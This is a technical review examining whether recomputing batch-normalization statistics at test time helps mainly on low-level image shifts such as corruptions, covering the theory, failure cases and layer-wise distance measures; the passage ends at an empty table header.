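# Do Low-Level Feature Statistics Explain Where Test-Time Adaptation Works?

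## The hypothesis and the background it needs

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model while it is in use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives. In image classification, the reason for adapting is usually a mismatch between the pictures the model was trained on (its source data) and the pictures it is later used on (its target data). For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs loses accuracy on blurred, noisy or foggy ones. Many classifiers store averages of their internal activity on the source data. One of the least compute-intensive forms of adaptation replaces those averages with new ones computed on the target data, without retraining the model.

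The benefit of test-time adaptation varies a great deal with the target data. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports that adapting ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, raised its accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on artificially corrupted photographs and by 3.9 on artistic renditions. Adaptation did not improve accuracy on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, even though classifiers lose accuracy on that set too.

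One explanation is that corruptions shift the averages of the simple visual features that a network computes first, and recomputing those averages can correct the shift. On this account, drawings and changes of content alter features that the network computes later, where recomputing the averages helps little.

### Layers and channels

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of learned filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and records how well the input matches the filter's pattern at every position. These outputs form a map called a channel. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes trained filters as feature detectors. The first layer's filters work on pixels, and each later layer's filters work on the previous layer's channels, so later filters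 can combine patterns from a larger part of the image.

Evidence that early and late channels respond to different things comes partly from studies that try to name what each channel detects. *Network Dissection* (2017) did this for AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. Colour and texture concepts dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, found parts, objects and scenes more often in the fourth and fifth layers. In the follow-up, paid raters also judged whether each label fitted the image patches that most activated the channel. The labels fitted best in the fifth layer and less well for textures, so the labels for early channels are somewhat less reliable than those for late ones.

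This is only a tendency, and it depends on training. Networks trained without human labels developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) infer from the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that most hidden layers capture texture and style more than shape. If they are right, even an ordinary classifier's late channels may detect texture, so a channel's depth is an unreliable guide to how abstract its feature is.

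### Batch normalization and recomputed statistics

The stored averages belong to a component that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For an activation $x$ in a given channel, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and offset. For a batch of $m$ images and a channel map of $p \times q$ positions, the mean and variance are each computed over all $m \cdot p \cdot q$ values in the channel. These feature statistics therefore measure how strongly a pattern occurs overall and how much that strength varies, but not where or in which image it occurs.

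During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each batch. It also stores values for the whole source dataset and uses these after training, so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. A trained layer holds four numbers per channel: the source mean $\mu_s$, the source variance $\sigma_s^2$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

Recomputing statistics replaces the first two and leaves everything else unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*, called the procedure AdaBN and computed the new values over all images in the target set. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, computed them over only the batch being predicted. Both methods work through the network's layers in order, because new statistics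 in one layer change the inputs to the next.

For example, suppose an edge-detecting channel has a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the source data, and blur lowers these to 1 and 0.5. A clear edge that produced an activation of 3 in the sharp photograph now produces 1.5. With the stored statistics, the normalized value is $(1.5-2)/1 = -0.5$, which in later layers counts as a weaker edge than average. With recomputed statistics, it is $(1.5-1)/0.5 = 1$, the same as for the sharp photograph (ignoring $\epsilon$).

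Estimates from a handful of images are noisy, and for that case Schneider and colleagues mix the two sets of statistics:

$$w = \frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the source statistics, the subscript $t$ marks the target estimates, $n$ is the number of target images, and $N$ is the number of "pseudo-samples", meaning that the source statistics count as much as $N$ extra images would. Setting $N=0$ discards the source statistics, and letting $N$ grow without limit recovers the unadapted model. The last formula averages the variances and omits the term for the gap between the two means that a true pooled variance would include. With $N=16$, adapting to a single corrupted image lowered the error of ResNet-50, even though that image's statistics had a weight of only 1/17. With $N=0$,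 adaptation needed about eight images to beat the unadapted model. Schneider and colleagues suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), an entropy-minimizing method, re-estimates the statistics and also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent to make the predictions more confident. Its gains therefore can't be attributed to the recomputed statistics alone.

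### The test sets

Most of the evidence concerns classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation. Seven other test sets appear repeatedly.

- ImageNet-C: Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the validation images at five severities each.
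- ImageNet-R: 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-Sketch: Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, gathered sketch-like images to match the validation set in classes and size; *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) puts the number at over 50,000.
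- Stylized ImageNet: ImageNet pictures in which a style-transfer program has replaced the original texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.
- ImageNet-V2: new photographs from a close repetition of the original collection process, the subject of *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unaltered photographs that survived a filter in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which removed every candidate that ResNet-50 classified correctly.
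- ObjectNet: crowd-sourced photographs with controls over background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes them.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) challenges the reported 40–45% fall in performance on ObjectNet, arguing that the original test ran object classifiers on cluttered scenes containing several objects. A low ObjectNet score may therefore reflect clutter as well as unusual viewpoints.

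Experimenters usually adapt to one ImageNet-C corruption at one severity at a time, so the shift is systematic, meaning that it changes all target images in a similar way. It is harder to tell from a test set's name whether a shift is low-level or high-level. Stylized ImageNet looks like art, but Burns and Steinhardt group it with ImageNet-C because it changes almost nothing except texture and style. A sketch removes colour and most texture, which are clear examples of early-layer features, and usually simplifies the shape too.

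### Four claims

The hypothesis contains four separate claims:

1. Synthetic corruptions mainly shift the statistics of early layers.
2. Recomputing the statistics undoes this shift.
3. Renditions, sketches and changes of content alter higher-level features instead.
4. Layer-wise statistic distances, meaning numbers for how far a layer's target means and variances lie from its source ones, therefore predict adaptation gains (accuracy after adaptation minus accuracy before).

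Claim 1 could be true and claim 2 false. For example, heavy blur might shift the statistics of edge-detecting channels and also erase the edges. Recomputing the means and variances would then rescale what is left without restoring the edges. Claim 2 could also matter in practice even if claim 1 were false, because recomputation normally covers every batch normalization layer and so could repair a systematic shift in late layers as well as early ones.

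Claim 3 is not about corruptions and could be true whether or not the first two claims are. It could also be false even if they are true. For example, sketches might shift early-layer statistics as much as fog does, but recomputation might work poorly on them for an unrelated reason, such as each sketch differing from a photograph in its own way, so that no single mean and variance suits them all.

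The "therefore" in claim 4 is the weakest step in the argument. Distances might track gains merely because badly damaged images leave more accuracy to recover, in which case the correlation would appear at almost any layer and would reveal little about the mechanism. The first three claims could also hold while the fourth fails. A very severe corruption can shift the statistics a long way and destroy so much of the image that adaptation recovers little accuracy. Distance would then predict error before adaptation well but predict gain poorly.

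### Three meanings of "high-level"

Claim 3 has a further problem, which is that "the shift is high-level" can mean at least three things, and they predict different measurements.

It can mean that the shift appears in late-layer statistics. The distances between source and target statistics should then be small in the early layers and large in the later ones. This alone does not explain why recomputing the statistics helps so little, since recomputation replaces the late statistics too. An extra premise is needed, for example that late-layer means partly reflect which classes are present, so forcing them back to their source values removes information the classifier uses. Burns and Steinhardt do describe deep layers as more class-specific than shallow ones.

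It can also mean that the shift leaves means and variances unchanged. Burns and Steinhardt make the stronger suggestion that abstract shifts "might not even register in the activations" of a model that never learned to detect the features involved. But activations can change a lot while every channel keeps its mean and variance. For example, the same patterns may occur equally often but in a new arrangement, or two channels that used to be active together may now be active in different images. In either case, distances should be small at every depth, and recomputing the statistics should leave accuracy about where it was, apart from the noise of estimating them from few images.

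Finally, it can mean that the model never learned the features it would need. Schneider and colleagues give this diagnosis for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They infer that the useful features are still present in corrupted images, because recomputation helps there, and that the features themselves are the main problem on the other two sets, where it does not help substantially. The second inference is weaker, since a shift that differs from picture to picture would produce the same failure, and they say that the shift in ObjectNet is not systematic. Statistic distances cannot show which explanation is right, because they could be large or small when features are missing. A more direct test would be to recompute the statistics, hold the features fixed, and fit a new output layer to labelled target images. If accuracy stayed low, the features would probably lack the necessary information.

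### Where the idea comes from

Ioffe and Szegedy wrote at the end of their 2015 paper that they planned to investigate whether recomputing means and variances would let a network generalize more easily to new data. Li and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They hypothesized that the weights store information about labels, while the normalization statistics store information about the domain, meaning the kind of data. In a pilot experiment, they took small batches from two image collections with the same classes, one of them drawn from Bing search results, and recorded the means and variances in a layer. A linear classifier using only these statistics could identify almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. They found that the domain influenced both shallow and deep layers, so this founding work does not give early layers a special role.

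In *Two at Once*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2018) introduced a layer-by-layer comparison of channel responses in ResNet-50. They compared ImageNet photographs with versions of them in the style of Monet, and found that the gap in responses shrank with depth. When they compared two halves of ImageNet with different classes, the gap was mostly in the deep layers, though partly in shallow ones. The researchers used these results to decide where a new architecture should use a different kind of normalization. The layer-by-layer comparison did not include noise, blur or fog, and they did not recompute any statistics.

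In 2020 several groups applied recomputation to corrupted images. Schneider and colleagues concluded that differences in channel means and variances explain most of the lost accuracy on these images. Nado and colleagues observed that corruption pushes activations outside their training range, and reported weaker results on more natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued that the statistics represent an image's style rather than its content. In a randomly chosen layer of ResNet-50, two clean batches of different pictures had very similar statistics, while clean and noisy batches differed more. Results from one layer and one kind of noise are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the idea underlies much of the later work.

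Style-transfer programs can work by aligning these same statistics between two images, and ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Burns and Steinhardt concluded from this that recomputing the feature statistics helps mainly when local image statistics change, as in ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet, and should do little for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

None of these works states the full hypothesis, which combines claims from several of them. Pan and colleagues link appearance to shallow layers, the 2020 papers report success on corruptions, and Burns and Steinhardt draw the contrast with more abstract shifts. Burns and Steinhardt's argument is about the kind of change in the image, so it would still hold if deep layers also encoded texture. Two of the claims are hard to reconcile. Pan and colleagues treat a painted version of a photograph as a change of appearance, which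 shows up early in the network, while Claim 3 puts paintings among the shifts that alter higher-level features. The two may be compatible, since a style-transfer program largely keeps an object's outline and a painter or toymaker often does not, but the Monet comparison does not show that ImageNet-R behaves differently.

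## Theory: which shifts recomputed statistics can undo

Recomputing the statistics changes only two numbers per channel, the one that batch normalization subtracts from every activation and the one it divides by. It can therefore completely cancel a shift that multiplies every activation in a channel by one constant and adds another. Burns and Steinhardt identify this as the method's best case and trace its failures to shifts that depart from it.

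### The exact case

Suppose a shift turns every activation $x$ in a channel into $ax+b$, where $a$ is positive and both numbers are the same for all images and all positions. If the source mean and standard deviation are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the target ones are $a\mu+b$ and $a\sigma$. Normalizing with the target values gives (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$)

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

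which is what the layer computed before the shift. If this holds for every channel in the layer, the later layers receive their usual input and the prediction stays the same. A negative $a$ would reverse the sign of every normalized value, so the result needs $a>0$.

For example, take a channel with a source mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a shift that maps each activation $x$ to $0.5x+3$. The target mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. An activation of 3 becomes 4.5. Normalizing it with the stored statistics gives $(4.5-2)/1=2.5$, while the recomputed statistics give $(4.5-4)/0.5=1$, the same as before the shift.

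A camera setting that multiplies every pixel value by one constant and adds another has this effect. Each first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its output also changes by a fixed factor and a fixed offset. The first batch normalization layer can then undo the change, except near the image's edges and where pixels have reached pure black or white. If the camera instead lowers contrast around each picture's own average brightness, the offset $b$ differs from picture to picture and the correction is only approximate.

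The derivation doesn't depend on depth, so a shift that first appeared in a late layer as $ax+b$ would be just as easy to undo. But it treats each channel separately. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, where they say that recomputation exactly eliminates a "diagonal affine shift". If a change of hue swapped the responses of a red detector and a green detector with the same mean and variance, the statistics would not change, but the later layers would receive the wrong input.

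### When images shift in different directions

Now suppose the shift adds 2 to the channel in half of the images and subtracts 2 in the other half. The offsets cancel, so the mean stays at 2, but the variance rises from 1 to $1+2^2=5$. Before the shift, an activation of 2 was normalized to 0. It is now either 4 or 0, which the recomputed statistics normalize to $(4-2)/\sqrt5\approx+0.89$ and $(0-2)/\sqrt5\approx-0.89$.

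Recomputation leaves the two halves as far apart as before relative to the spread within each half. It moves their means closer together than the +2 and −2 that the stored statistics would have given, but it also shrinks the standard deviation within each half from 1 to about 0.45. Four-fifths of the channel's variance now comes from the direction in which each image shifted, and no single mean and variance can remove it. Separate statistics for each half would undo the shift exactly.

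Recomputing statistics works poorly when a batch mixes several corruptions. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that features from different kinds of data form clusters with their own means and variances, and reported an average accuracy drop of 15.47% for existing adaptation methods on mixed data. To address this, they group images with similar channel means at each layer and normalize each group with its own statistics, blended with the source statistics. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, also describe recomputation as ineffective when domains are mixed.

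A larger batch makes the pooled mean and variance more precise, but they are still the wrong values for each group. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), accuracy on a mixture of 15 corruption types rose with batch size but stayed below the average from adapting to each type separately. That experiment used Tent, which does more than recompute the statistics.

### Nearly affine shifts

Burns and Steinhardt also prove a bound for shifts that are only roughly affine. Suppose a channel has a source mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $x$ becomes $ax+b+e$. The error $e$ averages zero, is uncorrelated with $x$ and is never larger than $r$ in size. Let $\hat{x}$ be the adapted activation, rescaled to the source mean and standard deviation, and let $\delta=r/(a\sigma)$. As long as $\delta$ is below 1, the remaining error satisfies

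$$|\hat{x}-x|\le \frac{r}{a}+2\delta\left(|x|+\frac{r}{a}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.05$, an activation of 1 ends up within 0.155 of its original value if the shift leaves its scale unchanged ($a=1$). The bound grows to 0.32 if the shift halves the scale, and to 2, which is too loose to be useful, if the shift cuts the scale to a tenth. The same leftover error does more damage when the shift has weakened a feature, because recomputation amplifies the error along with the signal. The bound applies to a single channel in a single layer, so it doesn't account for how errors from many channels combine.

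### Why a corruption might behave this way

Burns and Steinhardt give separate reasons for adjusting the mean and the variance, both based on the idea that a filter detects a pattern.

A shift can make the pattern more common in every image. Suppose a classifier has learned that green suggests a frog, and then every picture becomes greener. A moderately green picture is then no longer evidence of a frog, though an unusually green one still is. Subtracting the new, higher mean accounts for this.

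A shift can also make the pattern fainter, as blur does to edges. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation then restores the range of inputs that the next layer was trained on.

Burns and Steinhardt acknowledge that this argument is only an intuition. They support it partly by pointing out that recomputation works well on corrupted images, so it is somewhat circular as an explanation of why recomputation works. The argument also leaves out much of what noise and blur do inside a network.

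Blur weakens some edges more than others. Blurring an image and applying a first-layer filter are both weighted sums over neighbouring positions, and their order makes no difference away from the image's borders. The channel's new map is therefore a blurred copy of the old one. Fine stripes may vanish while a broad edge keeps most of its strength, so no single $a$ describes the change. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ResNet-50 at the middle severity of ImageNet-C that fit this objection. Recomputing the statistics changed accuracy from 38.0% to 37.2% under defocus blur and from 41.6% to 42.3% under Gaussian blur, although these are the plainest examples of edges becoming fainter. It did help with motion blur (37.7% to 50.2%), so the objection doesn't settle what happens for blur in general.

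Random pixel noise leaves a channel's mean unchanged in the first layer and raises its variance. Normalizing with recomputed statistics divides by this larger standard deviation, which shrinks the signal along with the noise, so the picture gets no clearer. But the noise also has a systematic effect after normalization, because most convolutional networks then apply ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. If normalized activations follow a bell curve around 0 and noise doubles their standard deviation from 1 to 2, their mean after ReLU rises from about 0.4 to about 0.8. Recomputation prevents this rise even though it can't remove the noise. Benz and colleagues found that recomputation made ResNet-50's features for images with Gaussian noise more similar to its features for clean images at all five severities.

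Recomputing the mean and variance corrects only straight-line changes. Mehrbod and colleagues developed a method that records 101 percentiles of each channel on source data and maps each target percentile to its source counterpart. They prove that, in an idealized network with one hidden layer, percentile matching inverts any strictly increasing change, straight or curved, as long as it is the same for every image.

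Matching percentiles is more flexible than recomputing statistics, but in practice it added little accuracy. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 512, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 19.4% without adaptation, 32.9% with recomputed statistics and 34.2% with matched percentiles. A standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76% on clean images, so the shape of each channel's distribution seems to account for little of the remaining loss. More likely causes are changes that differ between images or positions, changes that mix channels, and information destroyed by the corruption. The comparison is imperfect because percentiles are hard to estimate. At a batch size of 128, a better estimate of the extreme percentiles raised accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%.

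Even perfectly matched distributions would not guarantee accuracy. If two equally common classes swapped distributions in a channel, the channel's overall distribution would stay the same, but the classifier would confuse the classes. Burns and Steinhardt note more generally that aligning features overall may not align them within each class. They add that a standard error bound from domain-adaptation theory doesn't help. When some classifier makes no errors on either source or target, the bound only guarantees that target error is at most source error plus the difference between the two errors, which is always true.

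### Three failure cases

The exact result requires the same $a$ and $b$ everywhere. Burns and Steinhardt construct three examples that violate this requirement, each with a counterpart in real data.

Recomputing the mean can increase errors when only the class proportions change. Suppose two equally common classes have activations centred on −2 and +2, each with a variance of 1, and the classifier puts its boundary at 0. If 7/8 of the target examples belong to the negative class, the mean falls to −1.5. Moving the mean back to 0 adds 1.5 to every activation, which shifts the centre of the negative class from −2 to −0.5 and raises its error rate from about 2% to about 31%. Rescaling the variance makes no difference, because the boundary is at the new mean.

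On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a small ten-class photo collection, recomputation raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% when all ten classes were present. When the target data contained only one class, it reduced accuracy to below 50%. In tests that left some layers unadapted, deep layers caused more of this damage than shallow ones. Class proportions can easily change in real use. Vianna and colleagues studied ultrasound images in which fatty livers appeared in 84% of the training images and 69% of the images from another institution.

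**Changes in only some positions.** Suppose an image has two positions. Activations at the first are centred on 2 for one class and 6 for the other, and the classifier puts its boundary at 4. Activations at the second are centred on 4 for both classes and carry no information. If a shift sets the second position to 0 in every image, the classifier would still work without adaptation, because the first position hasn't changed. But the channel's mean falls from 4 to 2, so recomputing the statistics moves values at 2 to 4. This centres the first class on the boundary, and the classifier gets half of that class wrong. The new variance makes no difference, since rescaling doesn't move values that lie at the mean.

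In a test on real images, Burns and Steinhardt painted a black border on every picture, leaving only the central 25% of its area visible. Recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They plotted the activations and found that the border had distorted the scale of the central region, which still contained the object.

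This result is hard to explain by simply dividing shifts into low-level and high-level ones. A black border is a low-level change that is the same in every image and leaves the visible part of the object intact, yet recomputation makes its effect worse. Recomputation can fail even on a shift that is the same in every image if the shift changes some positions differently from others. But uneven coverage doesn't always reverse the benefit. Spatter covers parts of a picture with drops, and Mehrbod and colleagues found that recomputation raised accuracy on it from 49.4% to 59.4% at the middle severity.

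**Reweighted mixtures.** A single class can contain several kinds of images. Suppose half of a class's training activations are centred on −9 and half on −1, each with a variance of 1, and the classifier is right when the activation is below 0. Burns and Steinhardt change only the proportions, to 3/4 and 1/4, and for simplicity normalize this class by itself. The mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Restoring the old mean and variance moves the centre of the group at −1 to about +1.9, so the classifier gets most of that group wrong.

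A common training technique can produce the same effect. Many pipelines crop training images at random, and some fill the gaps with black padding, but they don't do this to test images. In one first-layer channel, the padding produced a peak in the activations that was absent for ordinary test images. The mean therefore fell at test time, and recomputation raised all the other activations. On clean images, recomputation lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.8% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet. Estimating the statistics on randomly cropped test images removed both losses, but it lowered adapted accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%.

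These failures also make test sets harder to compare. A small gain may mean that the shift is high-level, or that classes, croppings or positions changed unevenly.

### Recomputation as style transfer

Research on style transfer, in which a program redraws one picture in the style of another, gives another argument that means and variances capture appearance. An early neural method described style by how strongly each pair of channels is active together. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proved that matching these pairwise values amounts to matching two distributions of features, with each position in the picture counting as one sample. The calculation doesn't use the samples' locations, so the layout of the style picture doesn't carry over.

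Several of these researchers had also worked on AdaBN, and they tried its statistics as a simpler description of style. They adjusted a picture until the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel matched those of a painting, while a separate loss term kept its features close to those of the original photograph. The results looked like reasonable style transfers, but the researchers did not test whether a classifier could still recognize the objects.

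Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, made the adjustment in one step:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

Here $x$ holds the channel's activations for the photograph and $y$ holds those for the painting. A second network turns the result back into a picture. In the paper's example, a channel detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes gives the channel a high mean, and the formula gives the photograph's channel the same high mean while keeping its spatial pattern.

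In an experiment that supported the link to style, networks that normalize each image separately learned style transfer faster than networks with batch normalization. The advantage remained when all training images had the same contrast, but it became much smaller when the images already had the same style. This suggests that normalizing an image's statistics removes more than contrast.

The formula describes recomputed statistics when target data replaces the photograph and source data replaces the painting. Burns and Steinhardt therefore interpret recomputation as transferring the source data's style to the target data. This is one reason they predict that recomputation helps mainly when local image statistics change.

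The analogy has an important limit, because AdaIN measures each image separately, while recomputation pools many images. Huang and Belongie note that batch normalization centres a batch on a single style, while individual images may keep different ones, like the images in the earlier example that move by +2 or −2. Recomputation can correct the average style of a collection, but not each image's departure from that average.

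Style transfer also does not rely especially on early layers. Li and colleagues matched statistics at five depths of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, and found that higher layers captured coarser textures. Huang and Belongie applied their formula after the ninth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers. If these statistics represent style, they do so in deeper layers too, so the style argument supports claim 2 more than claim 1.

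### Is texture bias a sound premise?

Burns and Steinhardt also rely on the finding that ImageNet classifiers favour texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, people and networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When an answer matched either cue, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and the texture 77.9% of the time for ResNet-50. In a related test, networks that could combine information only within 9×9-pixel patches ranked the correct class in their top five for 70.0% of pictures from ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% from Stylized ImageNet. This suggests that small local patterns carry much of the information needed to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures.

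Burns and Steinhardt infer what the hidden layers represent from this preference, an inference that is uncertain even if the finding is right. A preference between two conflicting cues shows which one influences the output more, and a network could represent shape in many channels and still give it less weight.

Later work has also weakened the finding itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) argues that the conflict pictures spread texture across the whole background and include pieces of shape in what should be pure texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept about 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6×6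 grid. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. However, by their own measures the filter left about half of the texture, and shuffling creates artificial borders that may also cause errors.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about which texture the old cue-conflict images contained. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old benchmark but 0.49, or almost no preference, on their new one. They chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture and showed each cue in isolation, so their score measures how well a network recognizes each cue and doesn't directly show which one prevails when both are present.

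Burns and Steinhardt's prediction can still hold in a modified form after these revisions. An edge, a corner or a small part is also a local pattern that a channel can detect, and the channel's mean and variance still reflect how common and how strong that pattern is. The revisions do weaken support for their suggestion that abstract shifts leave activations unchanged because the network mainly detects texture. The affine result is unaffected because it does not depend on what a channel detects.

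### The difficulty for claim 3

Claim 3 places artistic renditions and sketches among shifts that alter higher-level features. But if channel statistics represent style, recomputing them should at least partly correct the shift to cartoons or paintings. Other researchers treat artistic style as visible in early features. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) assumes that an image's domain shows in its style, and sorts images into domains by the channel statistics of a network's lower layers.

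The modest gain on ImageNet-R is therefore not direct evidence that renditions are high-level shifts. At least three other explanations fit the theory.

- The styles vary. A tattoo, a piece of origami and a plush toy differ from a photograph in different ways, and pooled statistics can correct only what they have in common. Stylized ImageNet, with its random painting for each picture, has the same problem, and recomputation produced only a small gain there too.
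- The class proportions have changed. ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its statistics would differ from the source ones even if it contained ordinary photographs. ImageNet-Sketch avoids this problem because it matches the validation set's classes.
- The shapes have changed. A cartoonist may enlarge a dog's head and leave out its legs. New means and variances can make the remaining features easier to use, but they can't restore the usual proportions.

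Only the last explanation resembles claim 3. An experiment could distinguish it from the other two by rendering the same photographs, with all 1,000 classes, once in a single painter's style and once in many styles. If recomputation recovered much more accuracy on the single-style set, variety among the renditions would explain recomputation's weak results better than the level of the features would.

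## Layer-by-layer measurements of the shift in feature statistics

Claims 1 and 3 are about where in a network a shift appears, so testing them requires measuring the shift separately at each layer. Researchers calculate it from the source and target means and variances of the layer's channels. They use several formulas, and the choice can change which layers seem to shift most.

### Four distances

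The formulas treat a channel's activations as a normal distribution (a bell curve), which a mean and a variance describe completely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For one channel with source mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and target values $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)=\ln\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-\frac12 .$$

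Swapping source and target gives a different value. Li and colleagues, who introduced AdaBN, therefore added the two directions together. The logarithms cancel, which leaves the symmetric KL divergence:

$$D=\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}+\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-1 .$$

They averaged $D$ over a layer's channels, as Pan and colleagues later did. Schneider and colleagues define the Jeffrey divergence as half the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, so for one channel it equals $D/2$.

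The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far values have to move, in the root-mean-square sense, to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route. For normal distributions with diagonal covariance, meaning that the calculation ignores how channels vary together, its square is

$$W^2=\sum_c\left[(\mu_{t,c}-\mu_{s,c})^2+(\sigma_{t,c}-\sigma_{s,c})^2\right],$$

where $c$ runs over the layer's channels. The source-normalized form divides each channel's term by that channel's source variance:

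$$\widetilde W^2=\sum_c\frac{(\mu_{t,c}-\mu_{s,c})^2+(\sigma_{t,c}-\sigma_{s,c})^2}{\sigma_{s,c}^2}.$$

For example, suppose one channel moves from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Its squared Wasserstein distance is $0.5^2+0.2^2=0.29$. Another channel moves from a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 to a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 16, so its squared distance is $10^2+4^2=116$. Both channels shifted by the same amount relative to their original standard deviations, and dividing the second distance by $20^2=400$ gives 0.29 again. The symmetric KL divergence is about 0.42 for both channels and the Jeffrey divergence is about 0.21, because neither depends on the units.

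A raw Wasserstein distance can therefore be large simply because a layer's activations are large. Schneider and colleagues introduced the normalized form for this reason, noting that a network's first layer receives larger inputs than the others.

The formulas still behave differently after normalization. If a channel's mean stays the same, $\widetilde W^2$ is 0.25 when the standard deviation halves and 1 when it doubles, while the symmetric KL divergence is 1.125 in both cases. Blur tends to reduce the spread of an edge-detecting channel and pixel noise tends to increase it, so the normalized Wasserstein distance would be larger for noise even if both changed the spread by the same factor.

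All four distances measure how far the statistics have moved, not how much damage recomputing them can repair. Recomputation completely removes a shift of the form $ax+b$, even a large one. Damage that no new mean or variance would fix can occur even when the statistics shift only slightly.

### Photographs from different collections

Li and colleagues made the earliest of these measurements, on ordinary photographs. In the pilot experiment described earlier, they compared the Bing pictures with Caltech-256, a standard research collection, using Inception-BN, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from using one layer's statistics. When they plotted the statistics of batches of 64 images, the two collections formed separate clusters in both a shallow and a deep layer.

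The experiment shows that a picture's source detectably affects the feature statistics, but it gives little information about the size of the effect. A linear classifier can combine slight differences across hundreds of channels, so it can reach near-perfect accuracy even if each channel shifts only a little.

Li and colleagues' second experiment measured the size of the shift on Office, a collection of 4,652 images in 31 classes from three sources: Amazon product pictures, a webcam and a DSLR camera. They fine-tuned the network on the Amazon pictures and then calculated the average symmetric KL divergence at the outputs of the second convolutional layer and the last Inception module (a block of parallel filters), near the end of the network.

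| Source and target | Layer | Before recomputing statistics | After |
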